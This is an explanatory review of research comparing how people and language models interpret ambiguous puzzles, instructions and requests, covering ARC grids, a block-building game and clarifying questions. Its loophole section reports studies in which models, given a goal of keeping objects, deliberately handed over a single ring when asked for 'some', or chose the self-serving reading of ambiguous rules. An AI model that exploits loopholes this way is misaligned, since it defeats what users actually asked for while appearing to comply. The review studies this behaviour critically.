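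The models had trouble reading the puzzles as pictures, even though using pictures would seem to make the comparison with people fairer. Even with tools for analysing images, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right. It stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them, so it often understood the rule but then misplaced cells or got the size of the grid wrong. Judged by accuracy rather than by their stated rules, the models look more like people when the puzzles are text and less like people when they are pictures.

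More reasoning didn't remove the unintended rules. When Beger and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from low to medium on text puzzles without tools, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.1%, but the share of its correct grids with an unintended rule also rose, from 19.2% to 22.4%. Extended reasoning might therefore help with the altered riddles, where a model can notice that its answer doesn't fit the question, but do little for these puzzles, where the unintended rule fits every example.

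The models' stated rules may not be the methods they actually used. A model's rule agreed with its grid in more than 90% of cases, but the model wrote both in one response, as GPT-4 did with its rules for the wudsy shapes, and could have fitted one to the other. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of them. Some of this variation may come from the classification, since pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of rules. Still, one answer is not enough to conclude that a model uses a particular rule for a puzzle.

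### Scores on grid puzzles in late 2026

By 2026 the original ARC puzzles were too easy to show differences between the leading models. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) found that three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 84% to 89% on the 400 public training puzzles. They then tested whether models could use the same rule in other ways. Each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Each of five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

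Part of this drop is expected, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and there was no formal human comparison. But the models often failed one test on a puzzle even though they had correctly written the puzzle's rule as a program in another test. Each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one, much as o3's stated rules changed from run to run.

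People who write down the rules of these puzzles don't always agree either. One ARC puzzle shows grids three cells wide with one grey cell in each row, whose position determines the colour of the row. Two teams wrote programs to generate more examples. One kept the grids three cells wide, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both programs fit the original examples. When Beger and colleagues judged the models' programs for all the puzzles by the second team's broader examples, accuracy fell to about 3%. The researchers point out that a solver would have little reason to infer the broader rules. They also warn that a pair of grids they labelled invalid may be valid under another rule that fits the examples.

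High scores may also depend on the format. In a small test of GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &. The model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the model must have relied partly on the digits. It may have used their numerical order, or just had more practice with grids written in digits.

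Testing a solver on more grids from the same puzzle can show whether a right answer rests on the right rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models with downloadable weights, and no people. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, so in 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong. An unintended rule that sometimes gives the intended output would produce this pattern, but so would slips in writing out the grids. Asking the model to state its rule as well would help distinguish these explanations.

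Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, VARC, on the puzzles themselves. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% when trained on 24. Extra examples give any learner more practice, but they also eliminate rules that happened to fit the first three. The researchers had checked by hand that three examples were enough to identify each rule, and corrected the 6.2% of puzzles that were inconsistent or ambiguous. That check shows that the rule was clear to people, but they may not have considered other rules that a network could learn.

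## Instructions that leave out a detail

A solver who is unsure of a grid puzzle's rule can check a guess against the examples, but a builder told to "stack two blocks" has no examples and must choose a colour before starting. That choice shows how the builder understood the instruction, much as an answer to a disambiguating item does. Outside of puzzles, though, the builder can usually ask which colour to use.

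### What a speaker means beyond the words

Suppose a speaker asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for a stack of two blocks beside it. Most listeners would make the second stack blue as well. The second request doesn't specify a colour, but a speaker who wanted red would probably have mentioned it. Working out what a speaker means beyond the words is called pragmatic inference. In the standard explanation, from the philosopher Paul Grice, people understand each other because they cooperate and follow shared norms, such as being clear and giving enough information (summarised in Mayn, 2026, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*).

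Speakers can withdraw such an inference without contradicting themselves. "Stack two blocks, but make them red this time" makes sense, while "Stack exactly two blocks, but use three" is contradictory because the number is stated explicitly. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recorded sessions of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. One player told another to add a block to a finished row but didn't name a colour. The builder used the colour of the most recent block, and the first player corrected that assumption in the next message.

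If a speaker keeps leaving out details that turn out not to be the obvious ones, listeners can reasonably learn to stop guessing what is missing, but they have no reason to doubt the details the speaker does give. A listener who makes this distinction should become less sure about that speaker's vague instructions and stay sure about the complete ones.

People seem to adjust to the speaker. When listeners hear "the big...", they typically look, before the speaker has finished, towards an object with a smaller one of the same kind nearby, such as a big glass near a small glass. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) cite evidence that this habit depends on how competently the speaker uses language.

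Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, tested 96 people in a game where a speaker picks out one of three pictures by naming a shape or a colour. Suppose "green" fits both a triangle and a circle, and the speaker can send "circle" but not "triangle". A speaker who meant the circle could have sent "circle", so "green" probably means the triangle. One of the two speakers in the game chose messages in this considerate way. The other picked any true message at random, and so used "green" every time for the triangle and half the time for the circle. If both pictures are equally likely targets, then for the random speaker:

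probability that "green" means the triangle = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

The triangle is therefore still the better guess, but a riskier one. Accordingly, people mostly chose the triangle with both speakers, but their confidence rose with the considerate speaker and fell with the random one. Their confidence did not change in this way when a message fitted only one picture.

### Two speakers in a building game

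Bila and colleagues based Build What I Mean, a test for models, on a similar experiment. The builder works on a nine-by-nine grid and follows 20 written instructions from each of two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Eight of each speaker's instructions are complete, six omit a colour and six omit a number of blocks. The default is to copy the missing detail from the structure built just before. If an instruction asks for a stack of four green blocks and then for blue blocks next to it, the default is four blue blocks. The default is correct for all of Pia's incomplete instructions but for only 4 of Lisa's 12. After each attempt, the builder learns which structure the speaker meant.

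The human data come from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. People placed coloured blocks in a three-dimensional display and then saw a picture of the intended structure, while the models read and wrote coordinates. In the first version of the test, builders rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, each completed 30 sessions of 40 instructions. The table covers only the instructions with a missing detail, and the confidence figures come from the researchers' regression.

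| Model | Chose the default with Pia | Chose the default with Lisa | Confidence with Pia | Confidence with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |

Like people, the models matched the previous structure by default. They did so without any examples or advice on how to fill in a missing detail, and people also do so without practice. Pia's percentages don't measure default readings alone, though, because her feedback confirmed the default every time.

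All three models built over 95% of the structures correctly when instructions were complete, and their average confidence ratings were above 3.85, regardless of the speaker. Their ratings fell only when Lisa left out a detail, by about 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.3 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. People's ratings differed more between Lisa's vague and complete instructions than any model's did.

GPT-5.1's ratings also changed during a session much as people's did, falling with Lisa and recovering quickly with Pia. When Lisa came first, Gemini's confidence never fully recovered with Pia, which was unusual among people. Claude's ratings barely responded to the speaker, unlike the human average, but Mayn reports that some people in the building game never adapted either. Mayn also reports that people differed in what they expected of speakers beforehand and in how far they generalised from one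 speaker to the other.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini often guessed another colour or height once Lisa's omissions had misled them, and some people did the same. Guessing probably didn't help. The default is right a third of the time with Lisa. The blocks come in at least five colours, so if she has no favourite among the others, each of those is right at most one time in six. Claude was sensible to keep choosing the default, but it should have become much less confident.

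Bila and colleagues chose these three models partly because they gave vague instructions lower ratings than complete ones in a pilot. Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 built about as accurately in the pilot but gave top ratings to both kinds of instruction, so other models of the time may have differed more from people.

At the end, the researchers asked each model to compare the speakers. All three found Pia easier to follow and said this was because Lisa left out more, but each speaker had left out a detail 12 times.

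### When a question is worth its price

In the second version of the test, the models give no ratings and can either build straight away or first ask one question, which another model answers briefly and correctly. A model gains 10 points for a right structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. The researchers added the penalty for questions because models in a pilot without it had asked about almost every vague instruction.

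These costs determine when asking pays. Let p be the probability that the default is right:

Build without asking: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Ask, then build correctly: 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is better when 20p − 10 is less than 5, that is, when p is below 0.75. A mistake scores 20 points less than a correct guess (−10 instead of 10), and asking a question loses a quarter of that, so a builder should ask when the chance of a mistake is above one in four. Under this scoring, the random speaker in the picture game would be worth questioning, since the obvious reading was right only two thirds of the time.

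With Pia, p is 1 and a question wastes 5 points. With Lisa, p is 1/3, and the default loses 3.3 points on average. A builder who makes no other mistakes would score as follows:

| Strategy | Pia's 12 vague instructions | Lisa's 12 vague instructions | All 40 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 120 | −40 | 240 |
| Ask about every missing detail | 60 | 60 | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 340 |

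A builder doesn't know at the start which speaker is reliable, so 340 is not a realistic target. But a wrong guess leaves the builder only 15 points worse off than asking would have, and Lisa's omissions mislead two times out of three, so a few of them should be enough to learn from.

### Who asked whom

The next table gives the average number of questions to each speaker per session. The points follow from the accuracies and question counts.

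| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures right | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked about a missing detail, although its confidence had varied the most with the speaker. Gemini asked both speakers about almost every missing detail, and Claude asked both about most of them. Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable speaker without using that information when they act.

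Gemini got more structures right than GPT-5.1 but earned fewer points. It lost about 119 points per session by asking questions, half of them on a speaker it could have trusted. All three models scored less than the 240 points a builder could earn by always using the default and never asking. Ordinary building mistakes explain part of the shortfall, since Gemini got about one structure in seven wrong despite asking about nearly everything.

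The sample is small. The models asked 168 questions in total, which implies four sessions each. GPT-5.1 therefore asked one question in 160 instructions, and Claude asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34. The models clearly differ in how much they ask, but Claude's slight preference for asking Lisa could be chance or a weak form of the human pattern.

Several things could explain why GPT-5.1 didn't ask a question. The researchers' prompt included the sentence "Only one question is allowed", which could mean one per instruction or one per session. A model that read it as one per session would have reason not to ask. A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.1 estimated its chance of being right at below 75%. Conflicting goals are an unlikely cause because, unlike in some other experiments, the models had no aim that competed with the instruction.

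People asked Lisa a question about 37.1% of her instructions (297 questions) and Pia about 27.5% of hers (220). They lost no points by asking, and nobody answered. The difference shows that they had more doubts about Lisa's instructions, but not that they would have used points more wisely than the models.

The human figures also include only the half of the sample, 40 people, who asked at least once. The other half never asked, much like GPT-5.1. Over the whole sample, the averages drop to 3.7 questions for Lisa and 2.8 for Pia. Perhaps many of those who never asked would have done so if they had expected an answer. To find out whether people handle the trade-off better, researchers would have to answer their questions and deduct the same 5 points.

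People's ratings can also differ from their actions. In another experiment that Mayn describes, participants rated ChatGPT's pragmatic competence very highly, but in the picture game they took its messages more literally than an adult's.

### Building first and asking afterwards

Questions are less useful when mistakes are easy to undo. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 Minecraft sessions in which one player, the architect, could see the target structure and told another, the builder, what to do. At points where someone might need to ask a question, they gave several models the conversation so far and compared the models' replies with what people had done.

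The record contains 40 ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the red end". People almost never asked about them. Many were harmless, since it hardly matters whether "that's perfect" refers to the last block or the whole tower. Others led to mistakes. One architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder built without asking, learned that this was "not the one you just placed", and had to correct the work. A model given the same conversation asked which of two places the architect meant.

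People asked about missing details, for example "what color blocks?" and "how should they be oriented". The colour question came up when an architect wanted two blocks added beside a yellow one. A builder using the default from Build What I Mean might have chosen yellow without asking, so people don't always trust that default enough to act on it.

People also had a habit, which the models lacked, of building something and then asking "like that?". This makes sense in Minecraft, where a wrong block takes seconds to remove. If correcting a mistake takes no more effort than asking a question, asking first never saves effort, however likely the mistake is. Build What I Mean has no way to correct a structure, so it can't show whether people or models have this habit.

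For 16 ambiguous references to places or objects, Madge and colleagues counted questions that addressed the ambiguity. People and Llama 2 13B asked none, DeepSeek-R1 8B asked three and Llama 3.3 70B asked five. Llama 2 asked three when the prompt contained a worked example of step-by-step reasoning. But that example ended with a question about which of three blue blocks the architect meant, so the model may just have copied the idea of asking.

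The prompt weakens the comparison for all the models because it required them, but not people, to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the reply format had a space for one. Even so, Llama 3.3 did not ask about 11 of the 16 ambiguities. Madge and colleagues also report that models asked less about missing task details, but they give examples rather than separate counts, and in most of those examples the model asked much the same question as the person.

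### Finding out what a shopper wants

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that leave out nearly everything. Each example starts with a full description of a task, such as buying a particular toy excavator. A language model plays the user and opens with a request like "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. It also ranks 15 candidate tasks, and the main score is how often it ranks the intended one first. Random ranking would score 6.7%.

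The POMDP in the title is a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choosing actions step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here, what the user wants is hidden, and each reply gives the assistant some evidence about it.

The Stanford University researchers tested 14 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The tests covered shopping, professional documents and coding, with three levels of vagueness. The table shows the average over all the models.

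| Opening request | Shopping | Professional work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most vague | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Intermediate | 24.3% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Most specific | 27.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

Shopping probably stays hard because the candidates are real products from one Amazon search, and even a fairly specific request fits several of them.

The abstract compares the models' scores of 22% to 32% with a human score of 48%, which exaggerates the gap. The model scores are for the vaguest requests in all three settings. The human score comes from 50 people who played the assistant only in the shopping setting, with five products and the most specific requests. On those same products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. People clearly beat the typical model, but their 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be due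 to chance.

The result also depends on the choice of products. People did better than every model on an antacid and a pair of wellington boots, but nearly all the models beat people on dog treats. A different set of five products might have produced a larger gap, or none.

An appendix scores the whole ranking instead of just first place, and people score below all 14 models there, but that comparison looks unreliable. The score is 1.5 times the normalised rank (1 for first place, 0 for last) minus 0.02 per turn. For dog treats, people put the right product first in two thirds of sessions, which earns them at least 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.00 on average. Fifteen turns would take off 0.30, so the human score can't be below 0.70, yet the appendix lists 0.675. The researchers probably calculated the human scores on a different scale.

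Dai and colleagues then gave the models people's conversations with the simulated shopper and asked for new rankings. The median model's score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight models outscored the people. So people had gotten more useful information from the shopper than the models had, but were no better at drawing conclusions from it.

The models struggled partly because they stopped too soon. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 typically committed to a product after one or two turns, although it was told to ask questions instead of making assumptions. GPT-5.1 similarly tended not to ask Pia and Lisa questions. But a longer conversation isn't enough by itself. Qwen3.5 9B took six to nine turns and found the right product only 15.8% of the time.

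GPT-5.4 doesn't always stop early. In a separate check, real people described something they had bought. GPT-5.4 talked with them for about 12 turns and ranked the right product first in 50% of sessions. The check used different products and only about 25 shoppers, so the 50% isn't directly comparable with the human 48%.

These scores all measure accuracy on a designated task, so they don't show whether people and models make the same assumptions when they don't ask questions. The models ranked the candidate products after every turn, so their early guesses are already recorded. If people also ranked them before asking anything, researchers could compare how people and models interpret the request by default.

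### Training models to ask

Training can change how often models ask clarifying questions and how well they ask them. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3.5 9B for ranking the right product highly. Its score on the vaguest shopping requests rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, and the share of sessions in which it was confident but wrong fell from 53% to 19%.

Prompting seems to work less well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with prompting alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One depended on whether it asked about queries labelled ambiguous and answered the others directly. The other measured how much the user's reply helped a second, fixed model predict the correct answer:

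value of a question = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A question that brings no relevant information has a value near 0, however polite or sensible it sounds.

*CLEAT* (2026) found that another trained agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. When clear instructions were included, the agent chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95% of cases. The second score is needed because a model that always asks would get 100% on the first.

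Neither of these comparisons includes people, and both rely on labels that mark a request as ambiguous or clear regardless of who is speaking. If every missing colour or number counts as a reason to ask, a perfectly trained model would ask Pia 12 questions per session and lose 60 points for asking about details it could have inferred.

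## Naming the intended reading and acting on it

In Build What I Mean, GPT-5.1 became less confident when the speaker, Lisa, left out a detail, but it never asked her a question. Its confidence ratings would suggest that it adjusts to the speaker, while its lack of questions would suggest that it doesn't. Experiments on ambiguous tasks face the same problem. A researcher can ask which reading of a prompt was meant, or set the task and see which reading the response fits. Either result can look like evidence that a model shares a human interpretation, but a model can name the intended reading without acting on it, or the reverse.

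### Using a feature without naming it

Tamkin and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 outperformed people at labelling AmbiBench sentences, then checked whether the two models could describe what they were doing. After the 20 labelled sentences, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 "What is the [category withheld]?" They asked text-davinci-003 for its "best guess" instead, because it often replied that it couldn't answer without more context. They collected 10 answers per feature from text-davinci-002 and 20 from text-davinci-003, and sorted them by hand.

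Both models could sometimes name the intended feature when it was religious leaders or proper nouns. They struggled with the other four features, including negation, which people seem to adopt by default. Some answers named the wrong feature, such as animals when the letters depended on outdoor locations. Others, such as "The category is withheld," named no feature.

The model answered "animals", but it can't have been labelling those sentences that way. Subject and location varied independently, so labelling by subject would have got only about half the letters right. The model must have been using something closer to location.

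The wording of the question may explain some of the failures, since "The category is withheld" is a fair reply to a question about a withheld category. The samples are also small. A model that could name a feature one time in five would still fail ten times in a row 11% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues didn't ask people to name the feature, and people might not have done perfectly either, since those who learned the meaning of "wudsy" described their rules less precisely than they seemed to follow them.

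Tamkin and colleagues asked about the task after collecting the labels, so the question at least could not affect the labels. GPT-4's accuracy on the wudsy shapes fell when it had to state a rule before labeling them.

### Sorting requests by what they imply

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) compared people and models only on naming the intended reading. They wrote 30 messages that a user might send to a chatbot, ten for each of three kinds of implied request.

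| Class | Example | What a helpful reply does first |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it" | Explains |
| Direction-seeking | "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" | Suggests what to do |
| Expressive | "I feel so relieved today" | Acknowledges the feeling |

Fifty-one people read brief definitions and put each message in one class. Two people chose the same class 61% of the time on average, against about 34% expected by chance. The share who chose the most common class ranged from 43% to 100% across messages, with a median of 72%. Five models did the same task. The table shows how often each model chose the most common human class, and how closely its scores for each class followed the share of people who chose that class (R²).

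| Model | Matches with the most common label | R², information | R², direction | R², expressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 of 30 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 22 of 30 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 30 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 of 30 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 of 30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

GPT-4 matched the majority about as often as a typical person did, and GPT-4o matched it more often. GPT-3.5 did no better than picking a class at random.

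Which model is most like people depends on the measure. GPT-4o matched the majority label on four more messages than GPT-4, a lead that could be chance, but GPT-4 followed the spread of human answers more closely in every class, as measured by R². The two results can differ because a model that always scores one class a little too high can still have a high R², yet pick the wrong class when two are close. Hota and Jokinen dropped GPT-4 from their later experiments because GPT-4o had done better, which is true for the majority labels but not for R².

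The researchers then had models reply to the same messages, with or without a short description of the implied request. People rated the replies for relevance and quality on five-point scales, and gave higher ratings when the model had received the description. The clearest gains in quality were 0.40 points for direction-seeking messages and 0.33 for expressive ones. In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the description 68% of the time, though the researchers had picked pairs whose ratings differed widely.

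Mistral 7B matched the majority label on only 16 messages, but its replies were among the highest rated, along with GPT-4o's. Mistral 7B could apparently give a suitable reply without classifying the request as people do. The evidence is weak, because the ratings also reflect clarity and general usefulness.

If GPT-4o had already been acting on the readings it could name, the description should have helped it less than it helped the other models. The researchers found no significant difference between models in how much it helped, but their test could have missed one. They also didn't try an irrelevant or wrong description, so some of the gain may come from extra guidance of any kind.

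### Handing over one ring

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, report the opposite mismatch. They tell a model that it controls a robotic system and has, say, 100 gold rings. It must keep as many as possible but give rings when asked. A user then says, "give me some of your gold rings." A model that hands over exactly one ring has used a loophole, meaning it acted on a possible but unintended reading that suits its own goal.

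In a separate check that left out the goal of keeping rings, the researchers asked the models whether the user wanted one ring or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models chose "more than one" every time. The other three were small models. Those with 7 and 8 billion parameters chose it 87.5% of the time, and the one with 1.5 billion chose it 34% of the time.

With the goal in place, Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. The 480 trials are repeated runs of only 16 prompts, which combine four kinds of object with four starting amounts. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one object even when it had 10,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one, but the number generally didn't rise with its supply. GPT-4o and most of the other models gave more as the supply grew.

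In one explanation, Llama wrote that "some" typically implies a small, non-specific quantity, and that the smallest possible quantity is one. Choi and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The check is also fairly easy because it offers only two options. Someone who asks for some of 10,000 paper clips probably wants more than two, but a model that provides two counts as having complied. The models' answers show that they could rule out one as the meaning of "some", but not that they interpreted it as the same quantity a person would.

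Choi and colleagues also used 36 stories written for research on people. In one, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in a printer, and the worker can fill the printer, add a single sheet or refuse. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini again tended to choose loopholes, although they usually identified compliance as what the other person wanted. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also chose loopholes in some of the stories, but it picked the loophole as the intended action 41% of the time. Some of its loopholes may have been misreadings, which can't be distinguished from deliberate loopholes by the choice of action alone.

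### People use loopholes too

A person can also know what someone meant and do something else. For *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past, typically starting at age five or six. One child, told to do "some reading", read a sentence. In a small pilot, the researchers told children stories about loopholes, and one child explained, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant." That child could name both readings. So a model that hands over one ring doesn't necessarily interpret "some" differently from people.

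Adults in the same study expected that a child would get into less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) report in *Skirting the Sacred* that moral violations make intentional misunderstandings worse.

*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) gave eight models the same stories that 180 adults had rated. In one, a mother tells her daughter not to call her brother, and the daughter texts him instead. GPT-3.5 came closest to people's ratings of how much trouble would follow and how upset the other person would be. People found loopholes slightly funny, but no model reliably rated them funnier than refusals. The researchers also asked for new loopholes, and 77.4% of people's attempts qualified, compared with 59.9% of GPT-3.5's.

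These stories come from a larger study by Bridgers and others, published in 2025. Choi and colleagues cite its finding that people's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a superior, an equal or a subordinate. Murthy and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, saying that people prefer loopholes to open defiance when refusing would have bad consequences. Choi and colleagues found no consistent effect of this kind in the models they tested.

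Choi and colleagues also compare the models with people on the price of the objects, but they have no human data for this comparison. They expect people to be more willing to comply when an object costs only a cent, whereas the models that used loopholes did so regardless of price. That expectation seems plausible, but people might also enjoy being pedantic about paper clips because so little is at stake.

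| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Does a loophole bring less trouble than refusing? | Yes, in ratings by 180 adults | Yes, for most of eight models on the same stories |
| Can they invent one? | 77.4% of attempts | 59.9% for GPT-3.5 |
| Does the other person's status affect whether they use one? | Yes, in the 2025 study | No consistent effect |
| Do they use fewer when the object is cheap? | Expected, but not tested | No |
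| How often do they hand over just one object for "some"? | Not tested | 66% for Llama 3.1 70B |

### Did the goal or the ambiguity cause it?

Llama 3.1 70B may have handed over only one ring because the prompt told it to keep as many as possible. An employee with the same orders might do the same, since giving one ring literally satisfies both instructions. If so, the experiment shows how a model balances two instructions rather than how it interprets "some".

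The design can't settle this, because the check on what the user wanted changed the question and removed the goal at the same time.

| | Without the goal of keeping objects | With the goal |
|---|---|---|
| How many does the user want? | More than one, for nearly all models | Not tested |
| How many would you give? | Not tested | Exactly one in 66% of trials, for Llama 3.1 70B |

If Llama gave several rings without the goal, the goal would explain the single ring. If it still gave one, its behaviour would conflict with its stated reading even without the goal. The other empty cell matters too, because a model might answer differently about the user's wishes when its prompt contains a competing goal. When Choi and colleagues replaced "user" with "friend" and "some of your" with "some", Llama's average stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 objects out of 100, but these prompts still contained the goal.

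The goal can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o had the same goal and gave more. The ambiguity probably also matters, since a model has no excuse for giving one ring when the user asks for three. The researchers didn't test a request that explicit, but they included unambiguous cases in a card game.

In one example, a player gets 10 points if a card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model draws a black, heart-shaped card with an H and must get as many points as it can.

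| How the conditions are grouped | Does the card meet them? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| (Diamond and white) or H | Yes | 10 |
| Diamond and (white or H) | No | 90 |

Each rule also appeared with the two payoffs swapped. A model that always grouped the conditions the same way would therefore get the higher payoff half the time and score 50. A model that always chose the more profitable grouping would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3. When both groupings required the lower payoff, these models accepted it at least 93% of the time. They mostly followed clear rules but leaned towards the profitable reading of ambiguous ones.

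Llama 3.1 70B, which often gave a single ring, scored 51.4 in the card game, not significantly different from 50. Claude took advantage of the card rules but not of the word "some". Whether a model uses one kind of loophole therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will use another.

The card game still doesn't show that the models knew which grouping was meant. Choi and colleagues checked which payoff the opponent would prefer, but an opponent's wishes don't determine what a rule means. In a similar test with tax laws, Qwen 2.5 72B chose the lower tax more often than any other model. It also answered 96% of the time that the government would prefer the lower tax, so it may not have faced a conflict between choosing the lower tax and doing what it thought the government wanted.

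### What a test needs to include

A better test of "some" would fill in the whole table for both people and models. They would say how many rings the user wants or how many they would give, with and without the goal of keeping the rings. They would answer with a number, since "more than one" hides most of the possible differences. Each person would answer only one question, and each model would get a new conversation for each question, so that naming a reading couldn't influence the action.

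The test would also need a control in which the user asks for exactly three rings. A respondent who then gives only one ring is ignoring the request or unable to carry it out, not exploiting an ambiguity. The control is needed because a model can identify the task correctly and still fail to carry it out, as o3 did on some of ConceptARC's picture puzzles.

A model would share the human reading of "some" if, without the goal, the numbers of rings it stated the user wanted and the numbers it gave were both distributed like people's. If it gave fewer rings with the goal but still stated the same numbers for what the user wanted, it would not be acting on that shared reading. Giving people the same goal would show whether they do this too.

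## Base models and feedback-trained models

How a model responds to an ambiguous prompt may depend on how its developer turned the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then train it on people's ratings. Papers often don't separate these two stages and call a model "tuned" or "aligned" if it has been through either.

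Tuning tends to bring models closer to people's most common answer when most people agree. It also makes a model's answers less varied, which can move those answers further from people's when people disagree. Most of this evidence comes from surveys, games and translation, because experiments that compare base and tuned models on ambiguous prompts mostly lack human answers.

### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

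In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested the feature preferences of two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well, and the two rules gave different answers on the 1,200 test items. One rule was always the task the dataset's makers intended, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other used a feature such as the review's length, its final punctuation mark or the word "food".

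Both models generally sorted reviews by sentiment. Neither had a clear preference on online comments, where the labels could depend on whether a comment was toxic or on another feature, such as the religion it mentioned. The models differed on pairs of texts. In one of these tasks, the label could depend on whether the second text followed from the first or on another feature of the pair. The table gives the share of answers based on that other feature.

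| Feature competing with inference | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Word overlap between the two texts | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Whether the second text is longer or shorter | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the second text | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Si and colleagues conclude that davinci tends to prefer shallow features, such as word overlap, on sentence pairs. But its strongest preference was for genre, which is not especially shallow. It had almost no preference between inference and length, and it leaned towards inference over negation. Text-davinci-002 leaned towards inference in all five comparisons. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, davinci tended to follow surface features, while text-davinci-002 tended to follow the answer to the question.

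Nobody gave these prompts to people, so the dataset's own task is only a stand-in for a human default, and it may be a poor one. Webson and colleagues found that people default to inference when they see two texts and must answer Yes or No, but those people saw no labelled examples. Someone who reads 16 pairs, with a 1 beside every government document and a 0 beside every piece of fiction, might well notice the genre first. If so, davinci would be closer to people than the other model is. People in AmbiBench also seemed to find negation especially salient, but neither model preferred it here.

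Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have favoured inference because its tuning included similar tasks. Tuning had a clearer effect on how the models used instructions. Adding an instruction that named the intended feature made text-davinci-002 follow that feature more often, by an average of 12 percentage points for the dataset's own task and 24 points for the alternatives. The same instructions changed davinci's results by less than 3 points. Some of the tuned model's preferences were still hard to shift, and text-davinci-002 followed word overlap on just 52% of the test items even after the researchers replaced half the examples with ones that fitted only word overlap.

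### Practice with ambiguous prompts

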